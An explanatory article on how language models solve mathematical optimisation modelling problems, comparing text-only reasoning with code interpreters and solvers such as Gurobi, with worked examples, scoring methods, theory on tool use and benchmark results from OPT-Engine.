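# Tool calling and in-context reasoning in language models that solve mathematical modelling problems

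## Solving a modelling problem in text, with code and with a solver

A mathematical modelling problem is a practical question, posed in ordinary language, that someone has to turn into mathematics before a computer can answer it. Examples include how many tables and chairs a workshop should make to earn the most, and which power stations should run each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost. Such questions belong to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions under limits. Turning them into mathematics takes training that few people have. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of users of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, in which 81 per cent held advanced degrees.

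Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer a way around that barrier because they accept the question in the workshop owner's own words. The text they produce can either work out the answer step by step, with no outside computation, or be a program that other software runs to get the answer. Researchers call the first approach text-only, in-context or chain-of-thought reasoning. In the second, each request to an outside program, together with the reply, is a tool call.

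### Formulations, solvers and interpreters

A formulation is the mathematical statement of a problem: its variables (the quantities to choose), its objective (the quantity to make as large or as small as possible) and its constraints (the conditions that any acceptable choice must meet). Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models*, write the general form as

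minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

where x stands for the whole list of variables, f is the objective, and g and h collect the constraints. To maximise something, one minimises its negative. A choice of x that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and the best feasible choice is the optimum.

In a linear programme, f, g and h are all linear, which means that each variable is multiplied by a fixed number and the products are added. Efficient algorithms exist for these problems. A mixed-integer linear programme keeps the linear form but requires some or all variables to be whole numbers, as when they count lorries, or to be 0 or 1, as when they record whether a machine is on. This requirement makes most realistic cases NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models for Operations Research* that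 the number of feasible solutions often grows exponentially with the number of variables. They divide the methods into exact algorithms, which guarantee the best answer but can take very long, and heuristics, which are rules of thumb that find good answers fast but guarantee nothing. A constraint satisfaction problem has no objective. The task is to find any assignment that meets every condition, as in a school timetable or a Sudoku, or to show that none exists.

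A solver is a program that takes a formulation, searches for a valid or optimal answer, and can certify what it finds. Gurobi and CPLEX handle linear and mixed-integer programmes. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles logical conditions mixed with arithmetic. A code interpreter is a sandbox, usually for Python, where the model runs code it has written and reads the output. The interpreter needs instructions for finding an answer, whereas a solver needs only a description of what counts as one. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treat solver-aided and program-aided methods as separate families. In practice the two overlap, since a model usually reaches Gurobi by writing Python that loads Gurobi's library.

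### A worked example

Suppose a workshop earns 40 on each table and 30 on each chair. Every piece takes one hour of finishing, and there are 40 finishing hours. A table takes two hours of cutting and a chair takes one, out of 60. The shop can sell at most 25 tables. With x tables and y chairs, the formulation is

maximise 40x + 30y subject to x + y ≤ 40, 2x + y ≤ 60, x ≤ 25, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

On graph paper, the constraints form a five-sided region. Because the objective is linear, earnings rise steadily in one direction, so at least one corner must be optimal and comparing the corners is enough. Making nothing earns 0. Making 25 tables and no chairs earns 1000, and adding the 10 chairs that the remaining cutting time allows brings the total to 1300. Making 20 tables and 20 chairs, where the finishing and cutting limits meet, earns 800 + 600 = 1400. Making 40 chairs and no tables earns 1200.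 The optimum is therefore x = 20, y = 20, with value 1400.

The lines x = 25 and x + y = 40 cross at 25 tables and 15 chairs, which would earn 1450. But that plan needs 65 hours of cutting, more than are available, so the crossing is not a corner of the feasible region. Anyone working by hand therefore has to test each crossing against all the other constraints.

The same problem for Gurobi takes a few lines of Python:

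```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

model = gp.Model()
x = model.addVar()   # tables; Gurobi assumes x >= 0
y = model.addVar()   # chairs
model.setObjective(40*x + 30*y, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
model.addConstr(x + y <= 40)
model.addConstr(2*x + y <= 60)
model.addConstr(x <= 25)
model.optimize()
print(x.X, y.X, model.ObjVal)
```

The last line prints 20, 20 and 1400. The program contains no instructions for finding the optimum. A solver can also certify its answer with a proof, which consists of one multiplier for each constraint. Here the multipliers are 20 for finishing and 10 for cutting. Adding the two constraints, each times its multiplier, gives 40x + 30y ≤ 800 + 600, so no feasible plan can earn more than 1400.

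Furniture comes in whole pieces, so a careful modeller would declare x and y as integers. It makes no difference here, but it would if a table took three hours of cutting and 75 hours were available. The best fractional plan would then be 17.5 tables and 22.5 chairs, worth 1375, while the best whole-number plan would be 17 tables and 23 chairs, worth 1370. Rounding the fractional plan up to 18 tables and 23 chairs would break both limits.

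### Three routes to the answer

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the same models solve problems by three routes in *OPT-Engine*, a generator of optimisation problems with known answers, and published the prompt for each route. All three routes begin with understanding the question, but they differ in what does the mathematics.

**Text only.** The model picks out the quantities, writes a formulation, chooses a method, works through it line by line and states the answer. The prompt asks for these steps and forbids any outside solver. The model can misread a number, lose a constraint or choose a method that does not guarantee the best answer. In the workshop, making tables first because they earn more leads to 25 tables and 10 chairs, a workable plan worth 1300. Chen and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in the written steps of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the travelling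 salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities). The model listed all three possible tours for four cities, but for eight cities, which have 2,520 tours, it began by going to the nearest unvisited city each time and then tried to improve the result by hand. The model can also make arithmetic mistakes, and longer calculations give it more chances to do so, which is one reason text-only accuracy falls as problems grow.

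**Text with general-purpose code.** Here the model still has to devise the method, but an interpreter does the sums. For the workshop, two statements suffice:

```python
plans = [(40*x + 30*y, x, y) for x in range(26) for y in range(41)
         if x + y <= 40 and 2*x + y <= 60]
print(max(plans))
```

The program tries all 1,066 combinations of up to 25 tables and 40 chairs and keeps the best feasible one. This eliminates arithmetic slips, but it is easy to leave a constraint out of the "if" condition. The program also considers only whole numbers, so in the variant with 75 cutting hours it would report 1370 even if the products were divisible, like paint sold by the litre, and the right answer were 1375. Trying every combination also scales badly. Ten products with 41 possible quantities each give about 1.3 × 10^16 plans, which would take about five months to check at a billion a second.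 To avoid this, a model may write a heuristic instead and return a plan that is good but not optimal.

Chen and colleagues let the model use Python libraries such as scipy but not outside solvers. However, scipy includes its own linear-programming routine, and calling it may count as using a solver, depending on how strictly one reads the prompt. Scores for "code without a solver" on linear problems therefore need some caution.

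**A formulation passed to a solver.** The model writes the formulation and translates it into solver code. The solver then searches for a solution, and the model or the test program reads the result. The prompt in OPT-Engine instructs the model to identify the variables, objective and constraints, decide which variables must be integers, and write Gurobi code that names the main object "model" so that the test program can find it.

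Most of the risk now lies in the formulation. If the formulation omits the cutting limit, Gurobi will return 25 tables and 15 chairs, worth 1450, and correctly certify that plan as optimal for the wrong problem. Researchers call this a silent formulation error, in which the code runs and returns an answer with no sign that anything is wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about interpreters, which execute a wrong program as faithfully as a right one. Some constraints are hard to catch because the question never states them explicitly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a power-station problem, where "reserve requirement" means that the running plants must be able to raise their output if demand exceeds the forecast.

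Errors at later steps tend to be easier to notice. The code may crash. In the OPT-Engine tests, code from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, ran successfully on only 23.1 per cent of the knapsack problems (choose the most valuable items that fit a weight limit), against 99.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. The solver may report that no feasible answer exists, or that the objective can grow without end, as it would if the model forgot both the cutting and the finishing limits. On a large mixed-integer problem, the solver may run out of time and return the best plan found so far, which a careless reader of the output would mistake for the optimum. Chen and colleagues set a limit of 100 seconds, and no problem reached it.

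Accuracy also depends on whether the model sees the result of running its code. In the OPT-Engine set-up, the test program runs the code once and records the value, so the model cannot revise the code. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model revise its code after running it. Across nine benchmarks with 2,634 problems, this raised average accuracy for all 11 Qwen models tested, by up to 49 percentage points over writing the code once. The models ranged from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The consistent gain is good evidence that a single attempt understates how well models can do with a solver, at least when they are this small. It does not show that feedback corrects wrong formulations. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual loop sends back error messages,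 and a wrong formulation that runs without errors produces none.

Peran and colleagues also compare the routes by problem size, putting the limit at about 20 variables for models that search for solutions directly and in the millions for solvers. The figure of 20 matches a result they report for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both long superseded, so it probably reflects the models of 2024 rather than a limit of text-only solving. A more durable difference is that an expert can check a formulation line by line, and if it is right, the solver's guarantee holds.

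### How researchers score an answer

Most tests look only at the final objective value. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if

|answer − optimum| / (|optimum| + 0.000001) < 0.001

where the tiny added term prevents division by zero when the optimum is 0. For the workshop, 1399 passes and 1398 fails. Tolerances of this kind tend to help text-only reasoning, which rounds as it goes. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, adopted the same one-in-a-thousand margin for a set of finance questions precisely because language models could not carry long decimals accurately.

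A correct value can still come from a wrong formulation. Without the limit of 25 tables in the workshop problem, the solver still returns 1400, because the best plan uses only 20. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, found a case of this in an aircraft-assignment problem. The language model's formulation included two of the four correct constraints and one that did not belong. It omitted the capacity limits and the requirement that the variables be yes-or-no choices, but its answer matched the optimum exactly.

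Feasibility is tested separately from accuracy, and the test needs the plan as well as the objective value. In OPT-Engine, a plan is feasible if it has the right number of entries and satisfies every constraint. By this test, 25 tables and 10 chairs is feasible but not optimal, while 25 tables and 15 chairs is infeasible, despite its attractive value of 1450. Reporting feasibility alongside accuracy helps to distinguish models that produce infeasible plans from those that produce feasible but suboptimal ones. Peran and colleagues use "solver feasibility" in a weaker sense, to mean that the generated code yields a solution to the problem it encodes, which may not be the problem in the question.

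The optimality gap measures how far an answer's value lies from the best possible one, in per cent. The plan worth 1300 has a gap of 100/1400, or 7.1 per cent. It scores the same as a wild guess under the tolerance test but looks respectable under the gap, so whether text-only solving appears to work can depend on the measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the success earlier studies reported for text-only solving, because those studies rewarded near-optimal plans, which heuristics are good at finding. A gap also means little without the feasibility rate. For DeepSeek-V3.2 working in text only on the hardest network-flow problems (ship goods through a network at the lowest cost), the OPT-Engine results give a feasibility rate of zero and a gap of 0.00 per cent, presumably because there was no feasible plan to measure.

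Researchers can also convert the formulation to a standard layout and compare it with a reference. Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NL4Opt Competition*, scored the objective and each constraint as separate "declarations". For each problem, they counted as errors the model's declarations that matched nothing in the reference and the reference declarations that the model missed, up to the number of reference declarations. The score is 1 minus the total number of errors divided by the total number of reference declarations. The workshop problem has four declarations, not counting the requirement that x and y be non-negative. A formulation that omits the table limit has one error and scores 75 per cent. One that reverses the limit, to x ≥ 25, has both a spurious constraint and a missing one, and scores 50 per cent. This method catches the error that cannot be seen from the value 1400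 alone. However, it can penalise a formulation that is equivalent to the reference but written differently, for instance one that counts chairs in pairs. More recent methods therefore represent each formulation as a graph and test whether the two graphs match, according to Xiao and colleagues.

These scores depend on the reference answers being right, and often they are not. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts check seven widely used benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each fault. They found errors in at least 26.4 per cent of the problems in the NL4Opt test set and at least 54 per cent of those in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial cases. Some questions had missing or contradictory data, and some had the wrong reference answer. These faults probably distort a comparison between two routes less than they distort either route's score, since both routes face the same bad questions.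 But a score of 60 per cent on an uncleaned benchmark may reflect faults in the benchmark as much as the model's ability.

### How the routes developed

Two papers of November 2022 established the approach of having an interpreter do the computation. In *PAL* ("program-aided language models"), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) showed Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, a few school word problems with solutions in Python and had it answer new ones the same way. To test whether large numbers disrupted the model's reasoning or only its arithmetic, they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written steps hardly changed, which suggested that the arithmetic was at fault. *Program of Thoughts*, by Chen and colleagues, gave three reasons for the same design: language models make arithmetic mistakes,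 cannot solve complicated equations, and are inefficient at expressing long repetitions. Chen and colleagues noted that a model that gets each addition right nine times in ten will complete fifty in a row less than once in a hundred attempts. They had the model write out equations for SymPy, a Python algebra library, to solve.

NL4Opt, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in the same year, asked entrants to formulate problems but not to solve them. The organisers supplied 1,101 short linear-programming word problems and split the work into two tasks. The first was to label the parts of the text that name variables, limits and objectives, and the second was to generate the formulation from those labels. After the competition closed, the organisers gave the whole task to ChatGPT in a single prompt, and it outscored the winning entry on formulations without any training on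 the competition's data. However, experts judged ChatGPT's formulations by hand, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. ChatGPT's most common mistakes were wrong coefficients in constraints, followed by unnecessary constraints and reversed inequalities.

For the next two years most work on optimisation focused on the solver route. Reasoning models then revived interest in solving problems in text. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, taught o1 to use a long chain of thought productively before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1. Xiao and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these advances had not yet carried over to optimisation modelling, partly for lack of long worked examples to train on. By January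 2026 Chen and colleagues were treating text-only solving as a serious rival to the solver route, with published successes that needed explaining.

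## What theory predicts about reasoning in text and calling a tool

The case for handing a calculation to a solver rests partly on mathematics that doesn't depend on testing any particular model. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare a text-only model with the same model connected to a tool such as a code interpreter, and give what they describe as the first formal proof that a tool expands what a language model can do.

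### A proof that a tool adds solutions

The proof is about trajectories, where a trajectory is everything between the question and the final answer, including any tool results. A model's support for a given question is the set of trajectories it produces with probability above zero. Language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so this set excludes very little. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which contains only trajectories with probability of at least a threshold ε. If ε is one in a million, the empirical support excludes a correct solution that the model would write once in a billion attempts.

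Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. According to a theorem by Wu and colleagues, such training only reweights trajectories that the model could already produce, so it never finds a correct solution that starts with probability zero. This limit is the motive and starting point for Lin and Xu's work.

Lin and Xu prove that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only model is a strict subset of that of the model with a tool. Inclusion holds because a model with a tool can avoid calling it and write any text that the text-only model can. To show that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle, an idealised black box that returns m random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. The task is to give the oracle's output for an input x. A model connected to the oracle makes one call and copies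 the result. A text-only model has to guess, and succeeds with probability 1/2^m, which is below one in a million for m = 20. For any ε between the two models' probabilities of success, the correct answer is therefore in the empirical support of only the model with the tool.

This part of the argument is sound, but the example is very different from planning production. A solver can't work out the oracle's answer from the question, but can work out the best plan for a workshop from the numbers given, with enough written steps.

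The inclusion step also has a gap. It shows that a model with a tool can give every text trajectory a probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. Suppose ε is 1 in 100 and the text-only model writes a certain correct solution once in 100 attempts. If the model with the tool calls it half the time, it may write that solution only once in 200 attempts, which puts the solution outside its empirical support. So the inclusion holds for everything a model with a tool could be made to do, but not necessarily for one trained model, whose probabilities are fixed.

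### Why a short program can replace a long calculation

Lin and Xu's argument about length, which they call token efficiency, matters more for modelling problems. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A Python loop that checks every whole number up to N takes a few dozen tokens whether N is ten or ten million. A written trace needs an entry for every number, so for large enough N it exceeds any limit on the length of the model's text.

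To make this precise, they treat two trajectories as equivalent if they solve the same problem by the same core algorithm, and they call each class of equivalent trajectories a strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out in at least one way within B, counting the question, the model's own text and all traffic with the tool. Their second theorem is that, for any budget, there is a problem size at which the model with the tool has every feasible strategy of the text-only model and at least one more. (The published statement fixes the problem size before the budget. The proof chooses the size afterwards, and only that order works.)

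The theorem is about strategies, but a user cares about answers. To add the numbers from 1 to N, a model can skip the loop and write N(N + 1)/2. Lin and Xu's definition makes this a different strategy, so it does not contradict their theorem, but it does mean that a long trace for one algorithm proves little about the length of the shortest correct solution. Establishing that length requires a lower bound on every possible written solution, and such bounds exist for a few problems. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for several algorithmic tasks, the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the size of the problem. The proof applies to a simplified transformer in which each step looks at only a bounded number of tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses a different abstraction to derive linear lower bounds for three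 other problems, and reports that too small a reasoning budget substantially lowered accuracy in tests. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a chain of thought that raises accuracy beyond what the model could reach without it must contain tokens that build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the input.

These bounds do not cover linear programming, which transformers can in principle solve by reasoning in text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers whose number of written steps grows polynomially with the input can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, and linear programming is one of them. The length of the text is the only barrier, and it is a practical one.

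The program can also grow with the size of the problem. Lin and Xu's example of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns needs one line of Python to solve, but the equations contain a million coefficients. If these come in the question, the model must read them whether it reasons in text or calls a solver, and to call the solver it must also copy them into code without error. Using the solver saves the model the calculation. Finding a corner of a linear programme with n variables means solving n equations in n unknowns, and the schoolbook method, Gaussian elimination, takes 62 arithmetic operations for n = 4, 805 for n = 10 and about 668 million for n = 1,000.

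### An illustrative break-even point

A simple formula shows how this trade-off might work. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements. In text, the model has to set up the problem correctly and then get every step right:

text-only success = F_t × (1 − e)^N

Here F_t is the chance of understanding the problem correctly, e the error rate per step and N the number of steps. On the solver route,

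solver success = F_s × X × R

where F_s is the chance of a correct formulation, X the chance that the code runs and R the chance that the model reads the output correctly. N does not appear, because the solver does the calculation.

If e = 0.001, X = 0.95 and R = 0.99, then XR is about 0.94. If the two routes are also equally good at setting up problems (F_t = F_s), they perform equally well when 0.999^N falls to 0.94, at about 61 steps, which is roughly the work of solving four equations in four unknowns. At 500 steps, text-only reasoning keeps 61 per cent of F_t, while the solver route keeps 94 per cent of F_s.

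If writing a formal model is harder than understanding the question, with F_t = 0.95 and F_s = 0.80, the break-even point moves to about 233 steps.

| Steps | Text only, F_t = 0.95 | Solver, F_s = 0.95 | Solver, F_s = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 61 | 89% | 89% | 75% |
| 233 | 75% | 89% | 75% |
| 500 | 58% | 89% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 89% | 75% |

In general, the break-even point is close to

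N = [ln(F_t / F_s) + ln(1 / (X × R))] / e

Because the terms add, the 233 steps can be split into about 172 due to the weaker formulations and 61 due to failures in running code and reading output. Better handling of code can therefore remove only about a quarter of the text-only route's head start in this example.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The break-even points scale with 1/e, and measured values of e vary widely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found error rates of around one in a thousand for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model since superseded. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs. Each call covered a single move, and the prompt gave the strategy and the current position, so each step was about as easy as a step can be. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*,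 measured an error rate of 3.1 per cent for steps that followed a correct step in longer written traces. At that rate the break-even points of 61 and 233 steps fall to about 2 and 7.

The formula holds if the chance of getting each step right, given that all the earlier ones were right, is 1 − e, because the chance of N correct steps in a row is the product of these conditional chances. This condition is slightly different from assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

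The error rate per step probably does not stay constant. Guo and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on puzzles that ask for a list to be put into a target order by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, an error rate that starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 points with each swap fitted the results much better than a constant rate, and accuracy fell below one half at about 22 swaps. They attribute the rise to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant earlier tokens, spreading more thinly as the trace grows, but acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is a correlation. They also found that the error rate immediately after a mistake was 8.9 per cent, nearly three times the rate after a correct step.

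Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the constant-rate formula more directly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as long addition and reversing a list, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all since superseded. They report that (1 − e)^N fits poorly and that errors are correlated. In their account, small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. For one setting of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

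1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where r is a noise level. This curve stays almost flat at first and then drops steeply, which changes the break-even point a good deal. If one picks r so that the curve agrees with the simple formula at 500 steps (61 per cent), break-even for equal F moves from 61 steps to about 287, yet at 1,000 steps text keeps only 21 per cent instead of 37. Their curve did fail completely in one case, plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fitted again once the prompt imposed a fixed method. Models that switch methods between small and large problems, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did on the travelling salesman problem, may not follow any smooth curve.

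Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about text in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only some tokens, about 9 per cent in ordinary prose, depend on distant context and carry a serious risk of error, so reliability stops falling if the number of such tokens stops growing. They synthesise other people's results and fit no curve to data. Their argument also seems to describe hand calculation poorly, because almost every number in a calculation feeds into later ones.

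Models can also correct their own errors. If a model corrects half of them, its effective error rate halves and the break-even point for equal F doubles to about 123 steps, ignoring the extra steps spent on checking. It is unclear how often models do this. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared the first reasoning step with the final answer in a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1, and concluded that the usual view of self-correction appears overstated.

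Correction from outside the model works far better. Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They sampled several answers for every move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a margin of three cuts the risk per move to about one in a billion. The method used more than three million model calls, while a few lines of Python can solve the same puzzle. It also works only when each step is small enough that the right answer is the most common one.

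A model that uses a solver can also correct errors. If the code crashes, the model can try again. With X = 0.95 and one independent retry, the chance of running code rises to 0.9975, and break-even for equal F falls from 61 steps to about 13. The model can also detect some wrong formulations, for instance when the solver reports that no feasible plan exists. If half of the wrong formulations in the example with F_s = 0.80 led to such a report and a successful repair, F_s would rise to 0.90 and break-even would fall from 233 steps to about 115.

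Retries do nothing for a silent formulation error, however. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove the general version of this for a process that checks each result and retries the ones it rejects. The probability of getting through N steps with every accepted result correct is at least

[(1 − r^k) × (1 − a)]^N

where r now stands for the highest chance that the check rejects a result, k for the number of tries allowed per step and a for the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. More tries shrink r^k but leave a untouched. Only better results or a better check can reduce it.

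Assuming that X × R is about 0.94 is generous for weak models. Guo and colleagues gave their models an exact solver that needed only the starting list and the target list, so there was almost nothing to formulate. The models still failed on 6 to 24 per cent of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, because of mistakes in formatting, parsing and copying. At Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate of 24 per cent, break-even for equal F would be about 274 steps instead of 61. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell from 94 per cent on the shortest puzzles to 82 per cent on the longest, so a realistic formula would also let X and R, and probably F_s, fall with problem size.

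Even so, the solver beat text at every depth they measured. A break-even point is still possible, because in their fitted curve for GPT-4o, text matches the solver at about three swaps, which falls within the shortest group of puzzles (one to ten swaps).

### Why having a tool is not the same as using it well

Lin and Xu prove only that some way of using the tool reaches solutions that text cannot reach, or cannot reach within the budget. They do not estimate how often a given model will find that way, which is what F_s, X and R represent. A model that calls the interpreter with the wrong formula has the same enlarged support as one that calls it with the right formula.

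Their experiments show a large gain, with some signs of this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems. It solved 82 per cent of them at least once, against 68 per cent for the text-only version. Only the tool version solved 15.4 per cent of the problems, and only the text-only version solved another 1.8 per cent. Some of these losses may be chance, but they would also be expected if a model with a tool gives less weight to text solutions that work. The tool model is described as trained by reinforcement learning and the baseline simply as Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain may come from the training instead of the interpreter.

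The trained model also used its tool late. On AIME 2025, an American competition for school students, it made its first call after about 4,000 tokens on average, and on one hard problem it made no call at all in 4 of 16 attempts. After further training, the model made its first call after about 1,000 tokens and more than doubled its number of calls, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

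A call also has to be worth its cost. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) states the condition formally: a model should call a tool only if

gain in the chance of a correct answer > (λ / V) × extra cost of the call

where V is the value of a correct answer and λ converts cost into the same units. In the illustration with F_t = F_s = 0.9, if the right-hand side equals five percentage points, calling starts to pay at about 122 steps instead of 61. On long problems the extra cost can be negative, because the text-only route writes so much more. In the swapping puzzles of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o used an average of 1,847 tokens in text and 312 with the solver.

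To follow this rule, a model would need a fair estimate of its own chance of success before starting work. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares four policies: never calling a tool, always calling it, letting the model decide, and making the best possible choice for each problem. It finds the models' own decisions sub-optimal. Always calling a tool is not a safe default either, since reasoning with tools does not necessarily beat plain text when the question contains distracting material (*Are Tools All We Need?*, 2026).

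## Experiments that enlarge optimisation problems step by step

If errors accumulate with each step a model writes out, and the solver's part of the work adds none, then the gap in accuracy between in-context reasoning and tool calling should widen as the same kind of problem gets larger. Most benchmarks can't be used to test this because their problems are small and fixed. Chen and colleagues' conference slides list six well-known benchmarks, none of which goes beyond a problem size of 20. A model may also have seen published problems in training. OPT-Engine avoids both difficulties by generating new problems, with known answers, at whatever size the tester chooses.

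### How OPT-Engine makes a problem larger

The generator covers ten classes of problem. Five are linear programmes: ordering stock over several days, dividing money among assets, planning production, shipping goods to customers, and cutting pollution at least cost. The other five involve whole numbers or yes-or-no choices: the travelling salesman problem, the knapsack problem, packing items into as few containers as possible, job-shop scheduling (ordering the operations of several jobs on shared machines), and network flow.

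Each problem class has a size setting, such as the number of cities or days. In some classes, this one setting determines two dimensions of the problem. A network-flow problem of size n has n warehouses and n stores, so raising n from 5 to 10 increases the number of decision variables from 25 to 100.

A program first draws random numbers for an instance and solves it, drawing again if no feasible answer exists. A template then turns the numbers into a standard description, and a language model rewrites the description as a story in another setting. A language model and a set of fixed rules then check the story against the original description, and the system rewrites any story that fails. Because a solver produces the answer before the story is written, wrong reference answers should be rarer than in the hand-made benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues audited. They could still occur if the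 rewriting changed a constraint and both checks missed it.

Chen and colleagues generated ten instances for each class and size and scored the answers with their 0.1 per cent tolerance. Their main models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, both since superseded. With only ten instances, one answer shifts the score by ten percentage points, so individual points on their curves are noisy. For a closer comparison, they pooled the sizes of three classes into easy, medium and hard bands. Judging by the percentages, each band seems to contain 50 or 60 instances for the travelling salesman problem but only about 20 for network flow.

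### Accuracy by route

With both main models, text-only accuracy fell steeply as problems grew, while accuracy with the solver stayed high or fell slightly. The closer comparison used DeepSeek-V3.2 and added a middle route, Python without an outside solver. The table below shows the percentages of answers that were exact, feasible but not optimal, and infeasible. These figures are based on the assumption that every answer with the right value was also feasible, and some do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

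| Problem and band | Text only | Python, no solver | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, easy | 58 / 15 / 27 | 85 / 2 / 13 | 92 / 7 / 2 |
| Travelling salesman, medium | 10 / 60 / 30 | 70 / 2 / 28 | 86 / 10 / 4 |
| Travelling salesman, hard | 2 / 62 / 36 | 44 / 8 / 48 | 80 / 8 / 12 |
| Knapsack, easy | 89 / 5 / 6 | 88 / 11 / 2 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| Knapsack, medium | 78 / 15 / 7 | 83 / 15 / 2 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
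| Knapsack, hard | 46 / 16 / 38 | 79 / 9 / 13 | 96 / 4 / 0 |
| Network flow, easy | 10 / 30 / 60 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Network flow, medium | 0 / 15 / 85 | 85 / 0 / 15 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Network flow, hard | 0 / 0 / 100 | 75 / 0 / 25 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

Text fails in different ways on different problems. On the travelling salesman problem the share of infeasible answers rises only from 27 to 36 per cent, while the share of valid but overlong tours goes from 15 to 62 per cent. The average optimality gap grows from 1.07 to 11.72 per cent. This makes sense, because any order that visits each city once is a valid tour, and the hard part is finding the shortest. (Given how easy it is to write down a valid tour, 27 per cent infeasible is surprisingly high for the smallest problems. Some of these may be answers that gave a length but no complete tour.)

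In network flow problems, each warehouse's shipments must add up to its supply and each store's deliveries to its demand, so a single wrong quantity makes two totals wrong. Text-only answers were infeasible in 60 per cent of easy cases and in all of the hard ones. The knapsack problem has only one limit, the total weight, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did nearly as well on it in text as with a solver until the problems became hard.

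Python helped most where arithmetic was the difficulty. On easy network-flow problems it raised accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent. Every feasible plan produced with Python was also optimal, in all three bands, as one would expect if the programs called scipy's linear-programming routine. A simplex-type routine would have been enough here, because it returns a whole-number optimum for network-flow problems with whole-number data.

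On hard travelling salesman problems, 48 per cent of answers were infeasible when the model used Python, compared with 36 per cent when it reasoned in text. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the model losing track of global constraints. That may be part of the explanation, but some programs may also have returned no tour because they never finished. A program that tries every tour of 15 cities has to check about 44 billion.

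The solver route also declined on this problem, from 92 to 80 per cent. No instance ran out of time, so the cause lies in the formulations or the code. One possible cause is copying errors, since with twenty cities the model has to copy 190 distances from the question into the program.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For easy knapsack problems in text, 4.7 per cent of answers were feasible but inexact. Even if all of those plans had zero value, the average gap over all feasible plans would be 5.0 per cent, yet the reported gap is 5.62. Only 86.4 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's travelling salesman programs reportedly ran, although about 94 per cent of its solver answers were feasible. Discrepancies of this size do not affect the large differences between routes, such as 2 per cent against 80, but they make a difference of 89 against 88 meaningless.

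### From listing every tour to a quick heuristic

The collapse on the travelling salesman problem goes along with a change of method. DeepSeek-V3.2 listed every tour for four cities but had turned to a heuristic by eight, and the growth in the number of tours explains why. There are (n − 1)!/2 tours of n cities, which gives 60 for six cities and 360 for seven. If writing out and adding up one tour takes 50 tokens, the full list takes 3,000 tokens for six cities, 18,000 for seven and 126,000 for eight, while the test capped each response at 16,128 tokens.

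Dynamic programming is also exact but takes less work than listing every route. It finds the best partial routes first and reuses them, which takes 1,351 additions for eight cities. A model that wrote little else might just fit these under the cap, but the 56,331 additions needed for twelve cities would not fit.

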